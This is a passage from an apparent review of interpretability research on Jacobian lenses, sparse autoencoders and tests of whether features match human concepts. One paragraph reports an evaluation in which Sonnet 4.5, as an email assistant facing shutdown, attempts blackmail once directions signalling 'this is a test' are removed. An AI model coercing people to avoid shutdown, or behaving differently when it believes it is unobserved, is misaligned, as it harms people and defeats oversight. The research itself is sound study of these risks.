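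To test whether the lens directions are special, the researchers also derived a direction for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations on prompts about that concept. They approximated this direction with a positively weighted sum of 16 or 25 lens directions. The J-space is their name for the set of vectors that can be built this way from a few lens directions. They then repeated the exchanges, once with the part of each concept's direction inside the J-space and once with the remainder. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it, and in the other it had to answer questions that required an intermediate step.

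| What the researchers exchanged | New item among the model's top five words | Answer matched the new concept |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the directions' variance in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second, but it had most of the effect. The first result is less surprising, because the researchers had chosen the lens directions for their effect on the model's output. The second is better evidence that the model uses these directions in its reasoning, because the intermediate concept never appears in its output.

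A human concept should also work in more than one kind of question. Someone who believes that a story takes place in China rather than France will give different answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The researchers tested this with countries, months, animals and numbers, using four types of question for each. The same exchange gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and none of 48 for numbers. The lens direction for "France" therefore behaves much like the concept of France, but the model may not use the lens direction for a number when it calculates.

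### When the model uses a concept without its word

Even a concept that has its own word can affect a model's output through directions other than the lens directions. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

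The researchers found something similar with line width. The model could continue a passage and break each line at about the right column without any numbers appearing in the lens. When they asked it how many characters were in a line, numbers appeared, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

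In another example, a past-tense sentence strongly activated a separate tense detector, built to exclude the lens directions, but "past" stayed far down the lens's list. Telling the model to imagine a present-tense sentence in the past made the word more prominent in the lens but barely changed the detector's activation. So we can't conclude that the model lacks a concept because the word is missing from the lens, or that the text has a property because the word appears there.

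Gurnee and colleagues interpret these results by analogy with the global workspace theory of human consciousness, in which many processes in the brain share a small amount of information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the lens directions to thoughts that a person can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. Whether or not the analogy holds, the lens finds concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which are only some of the concepts it uses. In the middle layers, the J-space explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain.

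The lens can still reveal concepts that affect behaviour without appearing in the model's answers. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the emails. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. This suggests that the directions together represent something close to "this is a test", although none of them has that label.

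### What single words leave out

Many human concepts don't fit into one token. When the model considered blackmail, the lens showed only "black", which by itself suggests a colour. Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with another method, the template lens. They asked Claude to write short passages leading up to a particular word and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for other words and rescaled the result to emphasise what was distinctive. This gave directions for about 12,700 words, including "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". When they swapped the "Tchaikovsky" direction for the "Beethoven" one, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German instead of Russian.

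However, someone still has to choose the words in advance. A concept with no name in any language can't have its own entry, though it may appear as several loosely related words. The lens also lists words without showing how they relate, so a list of "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show whether the dog or the man did the biting.

The researchers couldn't make sense of some lists, and those from the first third of the model were mostly noise. They don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the lens can't detect them there. In a separate analysis with sparse autoencoders, they set aside features that mainly predict the next token and found that at most about 15% of the features in any layer were closely aligned with a few lens directions. The others often tracked details of the text, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

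The lens also gives words for a direction that has no good one-word description. For each of 31 languages, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's normal behaviour as an assistant from its behaviour when it plays other characters. The researchers then approximated each direction with a combination of lens directions. The first word selected was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. They took this as evidence that most of the directions still represent an assistant. "Recommendations" fits that interpretation quite well, but it would be hard to guess the role of an assistant from "policies" or "subsidies".

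### Which directions survive averaging

Averaging removes effects that point in opposite directions in different texts. Suppose that one direction in a middle layer represents dogs and another represents a statement being true. The "dog" direction raises the final score for "dog" by 1 whatever the question. The "true" direction raises the score for "yes" by 3 if the user asks "Is this true?" but lowers it by 3 if the user asks "Is this false?" If we look only at these two scores, the Jacobians for the two questions are

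[[1, 0], [0, 3]] and [[1, 0], [0, −3]]

and their average is

[[1, 0], [0, 0]]

The "true" direction has the larger effect on both questions, but that effect disappears in the average. The direction could still appear in the lens if it made the model more likely to say another word, such as "true", across many texts.

The average gradient outer product and the Local Interaction Basis avoid this cancellation because they average JᵀJ instead of J. In this example, that average is [[1, 0], [0, 9]], which ranks the "true" direction first. The Jacobian lens therefore doesn't simply rank directions by how much the output depends on them.

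Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out what it ranks instead. They show that the gain of the averaged Jacobian along any direction is a product of three numbers:

gain = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect on the final layer. It is large if the effect grows from layer to layer or persists over many later tokens. Lag coherence is the share of that effect that remains when we average over later positions in the same text. Context coherence is the share of that average that remains when we also average over different texts. In the example, the "dog" direction has a magnitude of 1, full coherence and a gain of 1. The "true" direction has a magnitude of 3 but a context coherence of 0, so its gain is 0.

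None of these numbers depends on how much the activations vary along the direction. This helps explain how the J-space can have a large effect on the model's answers but account for little of the variance. The lens directions themselves are not the singular vectors of J, though. The direction for a token is

σ₁(u₁·w)v₁ + σ₂(u₂·w)v₂ + …

where w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Each word is therefore a mixture of singular vectors, and the high-gain ones contribute most when they push the output towards that word.

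### A Bayes filter and a toy transformer

The formula for the gain is true of any network by definition, so Ostrow and colleagues separately tested whether they could predict which features a trained network's averaged Jacobian would favour. They invented a task with three hidden states, each moving around its own ring of positions. Some tokens reveal where the states are and others reveal nothing, so predicting the next token requires remembering earlier ones. The hidden states are ground-truth features because the researchers built them into the data.

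They first applied the method to a Bayes filter, a formula that gives the best possible estimate of each state from the tokens so far. They then trained two-layer transformers on the same task and compared the singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian with the directions that represented each state.

To vary the magnitude, they changed how often each state jumped to a random position. A state that rarely jumps influences future tokens for longer, so it should have a higher gain. The three states had an 80%, 90% and 95% probability of not jumping, and the singular vectors ranked the states in the predicted order in every transformer they trained.

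To vary the lag coherence, they changed how fast the states moved around rings of eight positions. A state that stays still affects successive predictions in the same way. A state that moves four positions at a time switches to the opposite side of the ring at each step, so its effects largely cancel when we average them. The states again came out in the predicted order, except in the second layer of one transformer.

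The test of context coherence gave less clear results. An earlier token determined whether the model should reverse what the next token seemed to reveal about a state. When reversals happened half the time, context coherence should have been 0, as it was in the Bayes filter. It was much higher in the transformers, although the order of the states was still correct. Some singular vectors also aligned with other information, such as whether the current token revealed anything.

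These results support the account of what averaging selects, but only in small models on an artificial task. They also don't explain why the directions should match human concepts. A position on an invented ring can have a coherent effect on the output, and so could a property nobody has named. Many useful concepts also have effects that change from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose looking for these with a family of lenses that weight later positions in a repeating pattern instead of equally. In the toy task, changing the rate of repetition picked out states that moved at the matching speed, and the researchers suggest a similar lens could help find information about syntax in language models.

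### High-gain and low-gain subspaces

The averaged Jacobian can also divide a layer's activations without assigning a word to any direction. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) take its SVD. The right singular vectors with the largest singular values span what they call the live subspace, and the rest span the quiet subspace. For Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, they set the live subspace to 1,536 dimensions.

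The researchers expected the live part to contain more of the information that matters for meaning, so they projected the activations onto it and discarded the rest. The projected activations did better than the originals on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes detecting properties of text from a limited number of features. Results on another benchmark were more variable. The researchers' own kind of sparse autoencoder did slightly better when trained on the projected activations than on the originals, but only when it could use very few features.

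The improvement suggests that the averaged Jacobian helps separate useful information from distractions. But the researchers warn that quiet directions may still be meaningful or relevant in some contexts. The "true" direction in the earlier example would be quiet, even though it determines the answer to both questions.

The researchers also had to choose how many directions to include in the live subspace. The singular values fall quickly at first, but the researchers didn't fix a single cutoff and tried several values between 768 and 1,792. Because they use the whole live subspace, small rotations among its singular vectors don't matter, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the SVD. For the same reason, we can't tell from the improvement whether any individual singular vector represents a concept.

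## Sparse dictionaries and whether a network has one correct set of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn any number of directions, at any angles to one another, whereas the SVD's directions must be perpendicular. The SAE instead requires that only a few directions be active on each input. In this sense, a feature is one entry, or latent, in the learned dictionary of directions.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

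Given a layer's activations h, the encoder computes how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the matrix W, the offsets b and c, and the directions dᵢ to minimise the average over many inputs of

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, and λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The directions must have length 1. Otherwise, training could make the penalty negligible by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to compensate.

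Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They deliberately chose a weak method, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the network itself could not. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

To see what sparsity buys, take the three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier example of superposition:

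d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose that only one feature is active at a time and that its strength is never negative. Let the rows of W be the three directions, with no offsets. If the second feature has strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.73), and their inner products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which gives (0, 2, 0), and the decoder recovers the original activations exactly. The other two features work the same way.

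An orthogonal basis can match at most one of the three directions. With the ordinary axes, for example, it takes two numbers, −1 and 1.73, to describe the same activations.

The recovery depends on the features staying sparse. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives each feature a value of 0.5, so the SAE's reconstruction is only half as long as the original vector. Even when only one feature is active, the penalty makes its latent's value too small. If the correct strength is 2 and the latent's value is a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2, or 1.9 when λ = 0.2. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents on each input.

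### When the data determine the concepts

In the example, we already knew the three directions. A researcher who has only the activations must infer them, and several sets of concepts might explain the same activations equally well. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this as a question of identifiability, that is, whether even unlimited data would single out one explanation. In this framework, an explanation consists of how often each combination of concepts occurs and how the concepts produce activations.

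One of their examples has only two possible activations, u and v, which each occur half the time. There could be two equally common concepts, one that always produces u and one that always produces v. Or one concept could be present three quarters of the time, producing u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while a second concept is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict exactly the same data. But when we observe v, we can be certain which concept is present under the first explanation, while under the second the two concepts are equally likely.

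More data can't settle this, so the researcher has to rule out some explanations by assumption. Squires and Ravikumar's main theorem considers all the ways of redescribing the concepts that stay within the assumptions. If the only ones left are harmless, such as renumbering the concepts, then the concepts are recoverable. For sparse dictionaries, three assumptions are enough:

- Each concept has a fixed direction, and the activations are exactly the sum of these directions multiplied by the concepts' strengths.
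- At most s concepts are active at once, and every combination of s concepts occurs, with strengths that vary over a continuous range.
- Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

The number is 2s because, if two different sets of s concepts produced the same activations, subtracting one sum from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2s directions.

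Under these assumptions, the data determine the concepts up to their order and scale. The order is arbitrary, and a concept with strength 2 along d produces the same activations as one with strength 1 along 2d. An SAE fixes the scale by convention, since its directions have length 1 and its latents can't be negative.

The three directions in the plane pass this test if only one is active at a time, because any two of them are independent. They fail if two can be active at once. The activations can then fill the whole plane, and if strengths can be negative, any other three directions would explain the activations just as well, provided no two are parallel.

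Assuming that concepts vary independently, instead of assuming sparsity, can also single out one set. Linear methods can recover the concepts if at most one of them follows a bell curve and there are no more concepts than dimensions. When they all follow bell curves, any rotation of them can produce the same data, and the SVD has the same problem.

Ordinary SAEs have no such guarantee. Their training doesn't enforce the independence condition, although researchers can check for it afterwards. Real concepts also often exclude one another, so not every combination occurs. In addition, SAEs never reconstruct a language model's activations exactly.

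### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and examined two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

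To compare two dictionary sizes, they inserted latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one. If a latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller dictionary already contained much the same information, which was now added twice. The similarity between the latent's direction and those in the smaller dictionary predicted fairly well whether the reconstruction would improve or get worse.

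The smallest dictionary, with 768 latents, was incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where that latent was active, the smallest dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the second-smallest dictionary's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to describe each of the 49,152 directions in one of their dictionaries using about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's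 meta-latents picked the matching latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

This is weaker evidence against the larger dictionary than the missing latents are against the smaller one. The meta-latents left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained. Related concepts also tend to have overlapping directions. A network could have a genuine feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany, and the second SAE would still break it down this way.

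Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect dictionaries of different sizes to find different features even if there is a true set. They prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary that is too small recovers the most common features in its training data, and a larger one adds rarer features. "Make sure" could have been too rare for the smallest dictionary. In one of their dictionaries of about 4,000 latents, a single latent responded to both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films. A dictionary with 131,072 latents had separate latents for the two.

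They also predicted that broad features which disappear as a dictionary grows should eventually return. A latent for the initial letter "a" first split into narrower latents for pairs of letters such as "ab" and "ap", but a good latent for "a" came back in the largest dictionaries. This temporary loss did not occur when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, so the cause was probably too strict a limit on the number of active latents. Such a limit may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries averaged between 35 and 44 active latents at every size. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. But they studied models that turn texts into vectors rather than generate text, so the comparison is indirect.

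Their dictionaries were also fairly stable when the training data changed. Between 26% and 59% of the latents had matches in a dictionary trained on different texts, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

### The same data with a different random start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The researchers then used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

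Two SAEs for Pythia shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run can miss features that make sense to people.

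The result depends partly on the kind of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other 95. They also tried other designs, including JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
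|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible design also explained the least variance, so reproducibility is a poor standard on its own. Principal components, for example, are the same in every run on the same data, barring ties, but that does not prove they are the network's features.

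Longer training reduced the share of latents that almost never reappeared, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. These latents were active less often than the stable ones, and removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

However, the unstable latents together occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This part was smaller than the one the stable latents occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that contained 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. Directions from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane.

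A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well long before its latents stabilize. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its latents. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. The paper also proves that two SAEs will converge on the same latents given enough data, provided that training succeeds and all the best solutions contain the same features, but more data can't make the second condition true.

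### Curved and multi-dimensional features

An SAE treats each feature as a single direction with a strength, but some concepts don't have this form. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle, and a natural way to represent a cycle is a circle. A circle takes up two dimensions, so no single direction would be enough to identify the day.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements like this in Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.) To check whether the curves affect the model's behaviour, they moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly.

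Suppose an SAE must reconstruct a circle of radius 1 using n evenly spaced directions, with only one latent active at a time. Each latent covers an arc and replaces every point on it with the nearest point along the latent's direction. The average squared error is about 18% of the total variance with 4 latents, 5% with 8 and 0.6% with 24. A larger dictionary always reduces the error by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, but no number of arcs gives the circle's true parts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in trained SAEs, which divided a circle into arcs when they had 4, 8 and 24 latents. It also warns that an SAE might use latents for finer arcs instead of learning rarer features.

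A few latents can also represent the circle by spanning its plane together. All of them are available for every point, and their combined values give the position. According to Bhalla and colleagues, real SAEs use an inefficient mixture, in which some latents respond to small regions and others overlap with them. A researcher looking at one latent at a time would probably not notice the circle.

They suggest that this helps explain why SAEs disagree between runs, since the arcs can start anywhere. A plain circle wouldn't cause much disagreement by the usual measure, though. If two SAEs each divide it into eight equal arcs, every direction in one is within 22.5 degrees of a direction in the other, which gives a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. Curved features could account for many mismatches only if they take up more dimensions or if the latents mix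 them with other things.

If some features have several dimensions, a dictionary could store groups of directions instead of single ones. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe such a method in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. It allows only a few groups, called blocks, to be active on each input, but doesn't limit how many directions are active within those blocks. They applied it to the image model DINOv3 and measured 32,000 blocks. Each block could use up to 16 dimensions, but most effectively used between two and four. One block represented arches, and the position within the block changed smoothly from the foot of an arch to the top.

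The method also gave a new description of the curve detectors in Inception v1, neurons that each respond to curves at particular angles. Fel and colleagues generated images of curves at known angles and found that a single block tracked the orientation continuously, while each neuron or SAE latent captured only part of it. One component of the block peaked once per full turn. Another peaked twice, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees.

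The count of dimensions is less conclusive than the curve example, because two ordinary features that usually occur together, such as snow and skis, could end up in the same block and make it look two-dimensional. With the curves, the researchers controlled the angle and saw that the block followed it.

### No correct set, or one that the methods miss?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not list the features the network truly uses. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. The training text also matters. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations have one. It also notes that replacing some of GPT-4's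 activations with the output of a 16-million-latent dictionary left its predictions only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

These results show that present SAEs don't produce a complete and unique list of features, but a network may still have one correct set. In Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs disagreed about the 20 features in the plane even though the researchers had put them there. Runs could therefore disagree because the network has no correct set of features, or because it has one that the method can't identify.

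There is also evidence of some underlying structure. About half the latents in the main GPT-2 experiment reappeared in nearly every run. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stable ones must reflect something the model learned rather than just the text or the SAE. The unstable latents repeatedly occupied the same region of the activation space. These results fit a network in which some features are single directions and others are planes or curved surfaces that an SAE divides differently in each run. On present evidence, that seems more likely than the view that all divisions are equally good, but nobody has produced a complete set of such features for a language model.

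Even if sparsity determined a unique dictionary, another criterion could give different features. The SVD of a Jacobian, for example, is also unique apart from ties and signs, but it gives different features because it ranks directions by their effects. An SAE is trained only on the activations, without regard to what later layers do with them. Every SAE trained on a layer might therefore find a latent for cats even if the task doesn't require distinguishing cats from dogs, as in the earlier network that told animals from vehicles.

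## Tests of whether a feature matches a human concept

A feature that reappears in every dictionary may still not match any concept that people use. Researchers test for a match in several ways, and some of the tests are much easier to pass than others. Suppose that a feature in a language model seems to represent dogs. This could mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

1. Labelling: a person or a language model looks at some texts that activate the feature and describes them as being about dogs.
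2. Prediction: someone who knows only this description can predict which new texts will activate the feature.
3. Coverage: the feature is active on all the texts about dogs and on no others.
4. Role: the network also uses the feature as people use the concept, for instance to conclude that the animal in a story might bark.

### Measuring the overlap

Let F be the set of inputs that activate the feature and C the set of inputs that contain the concept. Three common measures compare the two sets:

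precision = |F ∩ C| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ C| / |C|

IoU = |F ∩ C| / |F ∪ C|

F ∩ C is the set of inputs in both F and C, F ∪ C is the set of inputs in at least one of them, and the bars denote the number of inputs in a set. IoU stands for "intersection over union". Another measure, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It always ranks matches in the same order as IoU, because IoU = F1/(2 − F1), which increases as F1 increases.

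Suppose that a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, of which 1,000 start with "b". A feature is active on 2,700 tokens, including 970 of those that start with "b". Its recall is 0.97, but its precision is 970/2,700, or 0.36, so almost two thirds of the tokens that activate it don't start with "b". The IoU is also 0.36, and F1 is 0.52.

Some other measures do not show the problem. The feature and the concept agree on 98.2% of the vocabulary, because most tokens neither start with "b" nor activate the feature. If we treat the feature as either on or off, its AUROC, the measure Lin used for grammar, is 0.98.

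Precision can mislead in the opposite way. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the dogs and the cat. The table compares four possible labels for the neuron.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
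| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the right label. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they ask how well the label predicts the neuron.)

Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether a label describes them. This measures only precision, so an overly broad label such as "animal" would get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by taking a good label for a neuron and either randomly removing half of the inputs it applied to or adding enough random inputs to double the total. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Five methods passed, including F1, IoU and ordinary correlation. The score based only on the strongest inputs never fell when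 they made the label too broad.

### Two early methods

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used intersection over union (IoU) to label the neurons of image models. They collected pictures labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the concepts were marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they took the 0.5% of positions where it was most active and compared these with the area each concept covered. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

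That threshold is low, since a neuron and a concept that cover equal areas need to overlap on only about 8% of each. But a much higher threshold would have excluded common concepts. If sky fills 10% of the picture area, even a neuron that is active only on sky can have an IoU of at most 0.05, because it counts as active at only 0.5% of positions.

In one network, Bau and colleagues replaced the neurons of a layer with random perpendicular directions, and the number of different concepts those directions could detect was 80% lower. A network built on those directions could still compute exactly the same function. The match with human concepts was therefore a property of the individual neurons, and changing the directions could destroy it without making the network less accurate.

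The method can only find concepts that are in the dataset, and more than one concept can fit the same neuron. For one neuron, people chose the label "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered".

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, started from the concept instead. To find a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to separate a layer's activations on striped images from its activations on random images. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector. They then computed the derivative of the "zebra" score along this direction for many pictures of zebras, and counted how often it was positive. This is an early test of role, since it measures whether more "stripedness" would raise the network's "zebra" score.

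The procedure always returns a direction, even if the "concept" is a random set of images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated it, typically 500 times, with different random images for comparison, and accepted a result only if the share of positive derivatives differed consistently from one half. A direction that passes can still represent something that is only correlated with the concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

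### From a label to a prediction

A language model can often suggest a label for a feature even when the label doesn't reliably predict which tokens activate it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, 30 tokens that activated a randomly chosen latent and 30 that didn't, and asked it to give a rule that separated them or say that there was no clear pattern. It gave a rule for 79% of the latents. But when it had to sort new tokens using only the rule, it reached the pass mark of 75% for just 26% of the latents, where guessing would get 50% of tokens right.

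For most automated scores, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label, and then a model that sees the label predicts the feature's activity on other texts. The score depends on which texts the researchers choose. Researchers, including Bricken and colleagues, often use texts that strongly activate the feature for half of the test examples, because a rarely active feature might otherwise not be active in the sample at all. When Oikarinen and colleagues did this, making a label twice as broad lowered its correlation score for only 60% of neurons, compared with over 99% when they chose the inputs at random.

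### Features of untrained networks

If a high score shows that a network has learned a concept, then features from a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens matched the label.

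The trained and random versions often had similar scores, and for the largest model their results overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

The random networks' latents mostly responded to one token or a few; one responded to "papers" and another to "small". A random network can have such features because it still receives a consistent vector for each token, and random layers don't erase the differences between those vectors. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

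A label such as "the word 'papers'" can correctly describe a feature even if the match comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned. Lin's experiment on modular addition had a similar problem, because one block of eigenvectors existed before training.

Unlike the random networks, the trained networks had latents in later layers that responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader latents still had labels that predicted them well. The average score doesn't show this difference, and bad labels can also go unnoticed in it. For one latent in a random network, the strongest examples all contained "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but the language model labeled it "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

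Later work extended this criticism from the network to the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged but kept part of the SAE at or near its random starting values. They fixed the decoder's directions in one version and the encoder's in another. In a third, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting direction at or above 0.8.

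| Test | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training still shapes the partly random dictionaries. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction. When only the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn which texts should activate each latent, and the label score depends on this. A high score on these tests is poor evidence that training has found the right directions, though the results don't show that SAE features are meaningless.

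We can't check the label scores against a known answer either. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the scores in SAEBench. The automated labelling score was very repeatable, averaging 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five runs on the same SAE. Chanin tested whether other scores measured the right thing by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, but couldn't test the label score this way because the artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language.

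Some scores did badly on Chanin's tests. Two of them measure how deleting the latents most closely linked to a concept affects classifiers for that concept and for others. With 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse as the SAE's training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

### Do features match the letters of the alphabet?

Coverage is hard to test for most concepts because people disagree about which inputs count, but it is clear whether a token starts with "b". Zhang and colleagues therefore used first letters to test 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with between about 4,000 and 65,000 latents, on 168,964 tokens made up only of English letters. For each SAE and each letter, they found the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

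The 36 SAEs and 26 letters give 936 pairs of an SAE and a letter. The chosen latent matched the letter in only about 5% of these pairs, though a match required only that the latent cover at least 70% of the tokens that start with the letter and that at least 70% of the tokens it covered start with that letter. No latent in any of the SAEs matched a letter exactly.

In 55% of the pairs, the latent covered the letter and no other letter, but it was also active on too many tokens that started with something else. The median recall in this group was 0.97, and the latent was typically active on 2.7 times as many tokens as there were tokens starting with the letter. The earlier example, with an IoU of 0.36, has the same proportions. In the remaining pairs, the latent usually covered at least one other letter, or there was no suitable latent.

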